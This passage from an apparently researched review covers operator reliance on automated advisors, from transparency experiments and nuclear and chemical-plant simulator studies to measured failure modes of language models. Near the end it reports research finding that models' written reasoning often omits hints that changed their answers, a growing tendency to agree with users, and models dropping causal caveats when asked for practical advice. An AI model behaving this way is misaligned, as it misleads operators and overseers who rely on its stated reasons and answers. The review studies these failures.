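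The labels could not have helped much even if the students had used them perfectly. With a sensitivity of 1.9 and the best bias for an aid that is right 75 percent of the time, a person chooses correctly on about 86 missions in 100. Using the labels to adjust that bias to the 60 or 90 percent chance that the aid is right on each mission raises the total only to about 88. The aid is more likely right than wrong under either label, so the label only occasionally changes the best decision. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small gain.

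A confidence display can help more when low confidence means that the aid is probably wrong. In 2006 McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots an aid for decisions about ice on the aircraft, and pilots who saw its current confidence followed its wrong advice less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that the aid was right 89 percent of the time when its confidence was high and 25 percent when it was low. If high and low confidence were equally common and there were only two options, a pilot who always followed the aid would be right 57 percent of the time, while one who did the opposite whenever confidence was low would be right 82 percent of the time. Some of the pilots did use that strategy, so they also rejected correct advice when the aid's confidence was low.

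Experiments with other tasks have had mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether blue or orange dots were more common in a picture. An aid gave its certainty as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1, and none of these formats improved people's use of it. Wiczorek and Manzey found a benefit from alarms with an intermediate grade, such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high". Their participants had a second task to do at the same time. People with less time to check may benefit more from a simple label, so graded alarms may be more useful in a busy control room than these experiments with students suggest.

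### Prompts to check and detail on request

People who don't examine a transparent display closely enough could be warned when they are relying on the aid wrongly. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested such warnings in the vehicle task. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully, but not what to look for. The messages did not make people more accurate or increase the benefit of transparency. Students in Manzey and colleagues' Berlin experiment had also followed a wrong diagnosis despite instructions to check.

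Tatasciore and colleagues let people control the level of detail instead. They reasoned that someone who asks for information has decided it is worth reading. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants could choose the fuller display for each mission. They did not have to wait for it and it added little clutter, but they chose it on only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second. In the second, 21 students never chose it and 12 always did.

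Students in the first experiment chose more detail for missions they had rated as difficult. They did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money, whereas Loft and colleagues' participants had checked more when the stakes were higher. Being able to choose the level of detail did not make students in either experiment more accurate than having a fixed display. When detail is available only on request, people have to know when they need it, and they have no reason to ask if the aid makes an error on a mission that looks easy.

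The second experiment also showed that people need practice to benefit from a dense display. In the first block of 50 missions, students did equally well with the sparse and full displays. In the last block, those with the full display had higher sensitivity and decided faster. A short trial of a new display may therefore underestimate its value, at least for beginners.

### Reasons and ambiguous details

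In an Army experiment, people rejected more wrong advice when they saw the reason for it. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 people guide a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching camera feeds for threats. When the convoy approached a possible hazard, an aid called RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant accepted or rejected. Messages from a commander reported whether the hazard was still there. Six of the 18 suggestions each person received were wrong.

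One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog in the area. The third saw both, and how many hours earlier the reason had been reported.

| What RoboLeader displayed | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Correct suggestions rejected, out of 12 | Trust, from 12 to 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 58.6 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 54.4 |
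| Suggestion, reason and age of the report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 61.6 |

When given the reason, people accepted about two-thirds fewer wrong suggestions and rejected hardly any more of the correct ones. In signal detection terms, sensitivity rose from about 1.4 to 2.2, and the bias toward agreeing shrank from about −0.8 to −0.2. In the Western Australian experiments, the bias moved in the opposite direction. The reason probably helped because it told people which of the commander's messages to compare with the suggestion. Someone who read "dense fog" and remembered a message that the fog had cleared could reject the detour without studying a graph. The group that made the best decisions also gave the lowest trust ratings, so a designer who chose the display with the highest ratings would have chosen one that led to worse decisions.

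Adding the age of the report undid most of the improvement. Ambiguity explains this better than the information overload that Wright and colleagues had predicted. The display did not show whether a report from six hours earlier was still valid, so people had a reason for doubt but no way to settle it. The third group did not appear overloaded, since they reported less time pressure and frustration than the second group, and eye tracking showed no difference in mental effort.

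"Complacency" may be too harsh a word here. The experimenters had told every participant that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so someone who was unsure about an old report could reasonably think that accepting the detour was harmless. The experimenters scored that choice as an error and a sign of complacency.

A second experiment also gave participants information about the proposed detour. Showing them RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how many wrong suggestions they accepted, and individual differences mattered more. Reasons seem most useful when they add information that the operator could not easily work out from the rest of the display.

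### Does transparency help on average?

Reviewers who have combined these and other experiments disagree about whether transparency works. Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 experiments and described an overall trend toward a benefit, although results varied with the task and the kind of automation. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) pooled results statistically in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite both papers as evidence that transparency can improve accuracy without requiring more time or effort.

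Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi's doctoral research at the University of Toronto was much less favorable to transparency. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies, which did not show that transparency improves task performance on average. Rajabiyazdi had also run an experiment in which 24 engineering students used a machine-learning aid to judge the condition of hydraulic parts. Displaying the aid's decision rules, the weights it gave to different measurements, or both had no detectable benefit.

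Study selection explains part of the disagreement. According to Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Sargent and colleagues included 81 studies without specifying a basis for comparing them. Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments, of which 30 measured task performance. Her analysis of ten studies compared displays that differed by a single type of information. This tests the effect of one addition more fairly but excludes displays that add several types at once. It would exclude the Western Australian comparison between one level of transparency and all three, where the most consistent benefits appear.

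The conclusion also depends on which outcome a reviewer considers. The vehicle experiments offer more support for transparent advice if the outcome is speed, workload or the acceptance of good advice than if it is the rejection of bad advice. Even a single experiment can count as a success or as an uncertain result, depending on the measure. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, giving the reason clearly reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted, but its effect on the total number of correct decisions, which rose from 14.1 to 15.7 out of 18, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

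Rajabiyazdi's result also does not show that the average benefit is zero. Her random-effects model assumes that the true effect of transparency differs between studies. Suppose, for illustration, that the true effects average 0.3 standard deviations, a modest benefit, and have a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten studies, each with a standard error of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval for the average would extend about 0.36 either side of the estimate. That interval could easily include both zero and a substantial benefit.

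In the same example, about one new display in four would make performance worse, even though the average effect is positive. Rajabiyazdi finds "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle", which is easier to defend than the claim that transparency does not work. She had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, which would make transparency look more helpful than it is. A designer therefore cannot assume that a particular display will help and has to test it with its eventual users. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) began to do this in a full-scope nuclear simulator in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Such tests should include wrong advice, because a display can speed up decisions and raise trust without helping users catch errors.

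## Simulator studies in realistic control rooms

A full-scope simulator combines a replica of a plant's control room with a model of the whole plant, so researchers can watch licensed crews deal with faults that would be too dangerous to cause in a real plant. Findings from students only partly carry over to these crews. Crews benefited from seeing what small automatic devices were doing, but showing them what automated procedures were doing had no clear benefit. Researchers still disagree about whether more automation leaves crews worse off when the automation fails.

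### What changes with a licensed crew

A nuclear control room can have more than 8,000 displays and controls, including over 1,000 alarm tiles, according to *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Western Australian students compared only two vehicles, with everything they needed on one screen. A nuclear operator, by contrast, first has to find the relevant reading, perhaps while alarms sound for something else.

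Licensed operators know their plant well enough to form an opinion before the aid gives its advice. They also have habits. Watkins and colleagues cite a study in which experienced operators preferred to reset alarms by hand, even though automatic resetting was faster and took less effort.

Crews also divide the work among roles, which in a nuclear plant may include a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a shift supervisor and a field operator out in the plant. One person may catch a wrong diagnosis that another has accepted, which could not happen in the experiments with lone students. An aid can also help some members of a crew more than others. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 set of slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, shows data from an experiment in which a handheld device's effect on people's understanding of the process depended on their role.

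Written procedures specify what the crew should check and in what order, but experienced operators can still reach a safe state by many routes, which makes crews hard to compare. In some of the Commission's experiments, a member of the research team therefore plays the senior operator and keeps the scenario on track. This gives the researchers more control over events, at the expense of some of the teamwork that distinguishes a real crew.

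The most serious limitation is the small number of crews. Suppose eight crews each work once with a new display and once without it, and the display's average benefit is half the standard deviation of the benefit across crews. A standard statistical test would detect the benefit less than one time in four. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 34 crews. A moderate effect may well exist even when a simulator study finds none.

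Expertise in running a plant does not guarantee well-calibrated trust either. Watkins and colleagues cite 1999 research by Tasset and colleagues, in which operators trusted automation more when it was less efficient. They also cite Skjerve and Skraaning, who questioned how reliably operators judge whether an automated system deserves trust.

### Transparent devices and transparent procedures

For *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The first two concerned automation at the level of single components, of which there are five kinds:

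- Interlocks block an action that would be unsafe at that moment.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature, pressure or power.
- Limitations keep values within their operating range.
- Protections keep values from crossing a safety limit.
- Automatic programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

Devices like these can affect the plant without the crew noticing. An operator who orders a valve to open and sees nothing happen may think the valve is broken when an interlock is holding it shut. In the first two experiments, displays showed crews what these devices were doing, which improved their performance.

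In the third experiment, automation took control of the plant and carried out the steps of a procedure, while separate displays showed what it was doing. The benefits did not reappear. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency can make up for the hidden influence of small devices, but they advise caution about applying this to "agent-oriented" automation, which works through a task much as a colleague would. The procedure automation differed from the small devices both in what it did and in having its own displays, so either difference could explain the result.

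An experiment that Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau reported in 2010 suggests one reason. As Watkins and colleagues describe it, operators with a transparent display of the automation had better situation awareness and trusted the automation more, but did not perform better overall. They became worse at detecting disturbances in the plant, possibly because they could not watch the automation and the plant at the same time. This may be the same experiment as Skraaning and Jamieson's third, so it should not count as independent support.

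If attention is the problem, the amount of information displayed matters as much as its content. A symbol for an active interlock takes a moment to read and explains something the operator is already puzzled by, whereas following an automated procedure step by step is a separate task. The vehicle experiments could not have revealed this distraction, because the students had no plant to monitor while they read the Recommender's reasons.

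### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers also disagree about how much of the work to automate. Many accept the lumberjack model, named after the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. According to this model, as the degree of automation rises, people do better in routine work and have a lower workload, but they lose situation awareness and do worse when the automation fails.

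The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the versions of the automation by how much of the work they did, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means the result always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell. The analysts counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

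| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are consistent with the model. The trade-off was much steeper in experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In these experiments, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The analysts recommended keeping people involved in decisions wherever a breakdown would be serious.

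The −0.90 seems to come from only two experiments, both by Manzey and colleagues in Berlin. One compared the three versions of the spacecraft aid and found that the most automated version left students slightly worse at manual control but no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. In the meta-analysis, "performance after a breakdown" means taking over by hand when the automation has stopped altogether, so the figure is weak evidence about advisors that keep working but give bad advice.

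There is also little evidence about professionals. Only one of the nine experiments with a breakdown tested them, and those air traffic controllers did neither better nor worse with more automation. Because the method uses rankings, it also cannot show how large the typical loss is.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the model with licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although the model predicted it would fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear. They concluded that designers should be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

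Their 2018 slides describe what appears to be the same experiment, run in 2002 at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The statistics are consistent with 22 people who each worked with four levels of procedure automation. The rise in situation awareness was of borderline statistical significance. The slides give its effect size as 0.30, but the formula that reproduces their other effect sizes gives about 0.11 for this test result. The result is reasonable evidence against a large loss of awareness, but weak evidence of a gain.

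Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed three older studies, none of which is strong evidence against the model:

- In a 2002 experiment at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance after failures, workload or situation awareness. The statistics would fit just six people. Most of them were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.
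- In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took the plant from a cold start to 50 percent power, and operators stepped in when it failed. The researchers combined performance scores, expert observation, video and interviews to look for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. They narrowed the data to 17 probable cases, but closer analysis did not show the expected loss of performance. Automation was always high, so nobody could say whether the same operators would have done better with less.
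- For a 1998 study, experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classification by counting how many devices were active and for how long. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking.

The last of these is a problem for the model. To apply the model, a designer must know which of two designs is more automated, but in a working plant a scenario with more automation is usually also a different task. This matters less when choosing between two versions of the same aid, such as one that diagnoses a fault and one that also recommends a repair.

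Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey published a critique of the crew experiment in 2020. Jamieson and Skraaning had already answered two objections in their slides. One was that differences between scenarios added enough noise to hide real effects, and the other was that their questionnaire for situation awareness was unfamiliar. They replied that other Halden experiments with very similar methods had found the expected effects, and that the questionnaire had picked up differences between scenarios. This is a fair defense of the method, but an experiment with few crews can still miss a moderate effect.

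Another possible defense of the model is that automation does little harm until the degree of automation passes some threshold. Jamieson and Skraaning consider this as an explanation for the EDF result, since the procedures there may not have been automated enough to do harm. But unless researchers can say in advance where the threshold lies, they can explain away any result that contradicts the model.

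Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody had shown the trade-off in licensed crews, and the students' results are not a good enough substitute. But Jamieson and Skraaning's own data do not show that crews are immune to it. Watkins and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Qing and colleagues of nuclear plant emergency procedures, in which more automation lowered workload compared with paper procedures but also lowered situation awareness. Until someone tests many more crews with an unexpected breakdown, a plant would be unwise to assume that its operators' experience will protect them.

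### Automation that waits and automation that proceeds

Designers often try to limit these risks by keeping the operator's approval in the process. Watkins and colleagues compared two ways to do this in a computerized emergency procedure. Under "management by consent", the system waits for the operator to approve or override each step. Under "management by exception", it goes ahead unless the operator overrides it within a set time.

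Forty-five students with no experience of nuclear plants played a reactor operator during a loss of all alternating-current power, working through 25 steps with each version. The system was right about 90 percent of the time, and its errors were in two of the 17 steps that involved checking a reading or control. The students also had to watch twelve gauges and tap any that fell below 20 percent.

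Earlier experiments in the same programme had found that students and operators report similar workloads on simple tasks when the students' panels have 43 percent fewer controls. The researchers also removed the simulator's physical model of the plant so that every session would run the same way. Their results therefore belong between those from microworlds and those from studies of licensed crews.

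The students felt more rushed when the system went ahead by itself, plausibly because they had limited time to override it. They rated time pressure at 28 out of 100, compared with 19 when the system waited for approval. Overall workload was also slightly higher, at 25 versus 22, but that difference may be due to chance. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions.

Schreck and colleagues (2025) report nearly identical figures in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, so they seem to have analysed the same data. They also found that students responded to the gauges in 10.1 seconds when the system went ahead by itself, instead of 12.5. The automation apparently left students with more attention to spare, even though they felt more rushed.

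They also compared the students with an earlier group who had no automation. The earlier group rated their workload at 31, while students whose system waited for approval rated theirs at 22. Some automation may therefore have lowered workload, and further automation may have raised it slightly. But the earlier students worked in crews of three and did the steps in a different order, and either difference could account for part of the gap.

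This experiment cannot show which version leads to more over-reliance, because Watkins and colleagues measured how quickly students responded, not how often they let the system's errors through. Across this and a second experiment, they found that people who expected automation to be perfect had higher workloads and more variable performance. The researchers suggest that training could correct such expectations.

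### An AI advisor in a simulated chemical plant

Researchers in Turin and Dublin tested an AI advisor in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*). The advisor, which is not a language model, combines a probabilistic model of the plant, based mostly on physical equations, with a set of smaller programs that learned by trial and error to choose exact settings.

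The advisor detects a fault by looking for readings that are plausible separately but not together. Suppose the nitrogen controller is in automatic mode 90 percent of the time, and the nitrogen flow is low 5 percent of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 4.5 percent of the time. If they coincide only 0.1 percent of the time in the model, seeing both suggests that something is wrong. The advisor then checks whether a fault, such as a failed control valve, would explain the conflict.

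To choose a remedy, it predicts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps. For each possible action, it multiplies the cost of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected cost of an action = Σ (probability of an outcome × its cost)

The researchers put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million, so an action that leaves a 2 percent chance of an explosion has an expected cost of $20,000, and one that leaves a 0.1 percent chance, $1,000. The model can recommend only a range, such as a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A learned program narrows this to a single value, such as 5.6. If that value falls outside the range, the advisor shows the range instead. An engineer can therefore trace a recommendation to equations and costs.

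*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared four groups of 23 people, most of them master's students in chemical engineering. The first group had paper procedures and an unranked list of alarms. The second had the alarms ranked by priority, the third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth had the AI advisor as well. Everyone faced three faults. In the first, the methanol tank's automatic pressure control failed. In the second, the tank's main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the third and hardest, the reactor began to overheat during a flood of alarms, and the participant had to keep it under control until a field operator could make the repair.

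The advisor made people much faster at switching the affected system to manual control in the first two scenarios. The table shows the times for each group of 21 people.

| Scenario | On-screen procedures only | With the AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Reactor overheats | 190 seconds | 117 seconds |

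In the hardest scenario, the difference in speed could be due to chance, and the advisor had little effect on anything else. People with the advisor also kept the reactor from overheating for less time on average (680 seconds compared with 788), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The rate of failed recoveries did not differ significantly in any of the three scenarios. So the advisor mostly helped people do sooner what they would have managed without it.

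Ranking the alarms may have been more useful in the emergency. In the hardest scenario, the group with ranked alarms failed less often than the group without. But Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance alone.

People with and without the advisor gave similar ratings for overall workload, mental demand and effort, and only frustration was clearly lower with it, although Mietkiewicz and colleagues write that the advisor reduces workload. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) later analysed data from 41 participants in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*. People who had the advisor had smaller pupils, which the researchers interpret as a lower mental load, but pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. The calculation treats about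 91 measurements from at most 41 people as if each came from a different person, so the result for pupils is less certain than it appears.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues are mainly concerned that people with the advisor understood the situation less well. During each scenario, the researchers interrupted participants to ask what was happening, what they planned to do and what would happen next. People with the advisor scored significantly lower overall. In a questionnaire afterwards, they did not rate their own awareness significantly differently from people without it, so they may not have noticed what they had missed. The researchers suspect over-reliance. They think people who work through a normal procedure take longer but learn more about the fault, and they recommend using the advisor mainly when time is short.

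The evidence for this loss of awareness is not entirely consistent. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports increased awareness with the advisor in its abstract, but warns in its introduction that awareness may decrease. These papers draw on largely the same experiment, so they are not separate tests. The researchers did not design any of the scenarios to include wrong advice, so they could not test whether people with lower awareness were more likely to follow it.

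Not everyone over-relied on the advisor. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many people with the advisor preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realized they had no time for the full procedure, and several did not notice its suggestions immediately. Others tried to follow both, thought the two contradicted each other and gave up on the AI. The averages for this group therefore combine people who followed the advisor with people who ignored it, and may understate both how much time it saved those who followed it and how much it reduced their awareness.

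## Measurements of how language models go wrong

An engineer could trace a bad recommendation from the chemical-plant advisor to an equation or a cost. A language model's errors can't be traced this way, and people often call them unpredictable. That word covers several weaknesses, which researchers have begun to measure separately. The newest models invent fewer facts than earlier ones, and some state their confidence fairly accurately. However, their answers still change when a user rewords a question or offers an opinion, and their explanations read equally well whether the answer is right or wrong.

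### Questions that are easy for people

In 2024 Zhou and colleagues found that models failed more often on questions that people find harder, but still made errors on the easiest ones. People tend to assume that a model will struggle with the questions they find hard themselves, and this is only partly true. In the same year, Vafa and colleagues studied what people infer from seeing a model get one question right or wrong. These inferences predicted the larger models' performance poorly. When mistakes had serious consequences, a larger model could do worse than a smaller one on the questions people chose to give it.

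Both papers tested models that are now obsolete, but newer models still get some easy questions wrong. In December 2026 Google DeepMind published Humanity's First Exam, which measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly. The best score was 92.4 percent, by another company's model, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. If this is the share of questions the model never got wrong, it made at least one mistake on about one easy question in 13.

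The match between what is hard for people and what is hard for models varies by task. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of task and language, and GPT-5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with people's. With so few combinations, the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.75. In the word puzzles of *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92 percent of the time, although people found them easily. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations of 0.85 to 0.93 between the time people took to compare offensive posts and the length of six models' reasoning, but these are measures of effort rather than errors.

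Asking the model which questions are hard does not help much either. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics and separately had them rate the difficulty of each. They solved about 67 percent of the problems in each of the two quarters they rated easiest, and 38 percent in the quarter they rated hardest. The ratings were useful for finding the hardest problems but not for ranking the rest. An operator is unlikely to check an answer to a question that looks routine, so errors on those questions can do as much harm as errors during the rare upsets in the earlier example.

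### Asking the same question again

Some models now give nearly the same answer each time they get the same prompt. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a test in which models predicted a person's survey answers ten times from the same profile. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or 0.98. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one survey item and 0.77 on another.

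A model's "temperature" controls how randomly it chooses words, and engineers often set it to zero to try to remove the variation. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero was no more consistent than nine models without that setting. One reason is that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many other requests a server is handling, and that difference can change a word and then everything after it.

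Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of a set of research and customer-service tasks. If p is the share of runs in which a model succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A model that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36 for consistency. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over two years of new releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, such as a failed connection to a tool, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

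A model that fails every time also scores 1 on this measure. An operator who gets the same answer twice therefore learns something about the model's consistency, but not necessarily about the state of the plant.

### Estimating the uncertainty of an answer

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory use this variation as a warning sign. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models* (Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes a check designed for nuclear plant staff without special expertise. The user asks a question in several wordings and compares the answers. If the answers disagree, the question may be ambiguous, or the model may lack the information to answer it.

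To put a number on the comparison, they used cosine similarity. Software turns each answer into a list of word counts, A or B, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the lists:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Identical answers score 1, and answers with no words in common score 0. The measure ignores meaning, so "the valve is open" and "the valve is not open" score 4 / √(4 × 5), or about 0.89, if every word counts. Lybeck and colleagues use a similar pair of sentences to warn about this problem.

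A laboratory assistant built on GPT-4o was asked three questions, each in three wordings. The first was about trash racks, the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. The answers were correct and scored 85 to 88 percent.

The second asked for the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in nuclear plants. The assistant gave 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. Two answers differed only in the number and scored 95 percent against each other, while a wordier answer scored about 64 percent against the others, so the score mostly reflected length. More seriously, none of the answers mentioned temperature, although the alloy's stiffness falls from 211 gigapascals at room temperature to 125.5 at 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit. An engineer working on a part that hot would have seen three answers that agreed within 2 percent but were all about two-thirds too high.

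The third question was how stress affects the time operators take to complete an action. All three answers were that stress slows operators down. They left out that some kinds of acute stress speed people up and cause more errors.

Repeating a question measures how much the answers vary, not how accurate they are. A model may give the same wrong answer every time if its training text contains a common mistake, the question omits a condition, or the advisor retrieves an out-of-date document. Lybeck and colleagues also asked all three wordings in one conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones and made them agree more. Asking each wording in a separate conversation would be a better test.

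*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) describes a more thorough version, with 30 repetitions, five rewordings and software that compares meanings instead of counting words. This should help with the missing "not". Disagreement is a good reason to check an answer, but agreement is only a weak reason to skip the check, because the method cannot detect an error that all the answers share.

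### Stated confidence

Lybeck and colleagues also suggest asking the model how confident it is. How useful its reply is varies greatly between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unanswerable, such as one about the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that states 90 percent scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A model that guesses among four options and states 25 percent averages 0.1875.

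Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was worse calibrated than Google's previous generation of models.

A model's stated confidence can also be useless for deciding which answers to check. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 41 financial questions from a folder of documents, three times each. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 answers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.5, but only 83 percent of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. When it stated 90 or more, its confidence averaged 94.5 and 95 percent of its answers were right. That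 fell to 89 percent when the folder also contained irrelevant documents. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol was probably somewhat less overconfident than these figures suggest.

Rabanser and colleagues found a similar split over time. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, but on the harder of the study's two sets of tasks, their confidence did not separate successes from failures (called resolution in research on operators' trust) any better than that of earlier models.

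A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions that measures both this and accuracy. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate at 79 percent. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate at 4 percent, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8 percent. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. A model that often declines can therefore have a low rate without knowing much, so a buyer comparing advisors needs to look at accuracy as well.

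### What the user adds to the question

Language models can become less cautious about causal claims when asked for practical advice. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) correlations between AI use and organizational performance. The evidence was always too weak to show that one caused the other. The models pointed this out in 92 to 100 percent of their answers when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7 to 18 percent when it asked for practical advice. None of the models was clearly better than the rest.

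When asked once to reconsider the causal relationships, the models restored the warning in 71 to 100 percent of cases. So they could give the warning but usually left it out when someone wanted a recommendation. An operator who asks "what should I do about this alarm?" may likewise get fewer warnings than one who asks whether the evidence establishes the cause, although Okumura did not test technical questions.

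Irrelevant information can also change an answer. Akimitsu added a passage to each problem, usually about 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. It lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. The loss was 18 points on the problems that models had rated easiest and 6 on those they had rated hardest. If the same holds for questions about a plant, an operator who pastes in a whole alarm list may get a worse diagnosis.

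### Explanations

When Akimitsu's prompts asked models to explain their answers, adding an irrelevant passage lowered accuracy from 62 to 49 percent. The share of responses whose answer followed from the reasoning shown barely changed, from 86 to 85 percent. A reader who checks only whether the reasoning supports the answer would miss most of these errors.

An explanation can also be sound without describing how the model reached its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked for cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but an operator cannot assume that the displayed reasons produced the diagnosis.

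### Updates

Developers replace their models every few months, and the replacements mostly make fewer errors. Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes how Stanford researchers re-tested weaknesses reported in earlier papers. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first reported, and the newest models almost never invented references. Three weaknesses had grown, including the tendency to agree with the user.

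In September 2026 OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 9.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. It had first published 12.2 and 4.2 percent, then changed both figures within hours (Fortune, 2026). The improvement is large either way, but the rates evidently depend on how the company measures them.

These averages do not show whether a model now gets different questions wrong. Suppose an advisor gets 100 of 1,000 plant questions wrong, and an update cuts this to 50, of which 30 are questions it used to get right. The advisor makes half as many errors, but most of them are now on questions where operators had learned to trust it. To find those 30, a plant would have to keep a fixed set of questions and compare the answers one by one after each update. A plant that runs the model on its own isolated computers can at least choose when to update.

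### A language model above a diagnostic tool

Many plants already have diagnostic software, so a language-model advisor will often have to assess another program's diagnosis. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested how well models do this. The main experiment, published in October 2026, used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Twenty-five runs simulated normal operation, and 25 simulated each of five faults, such as a sticking cooling-water valve.

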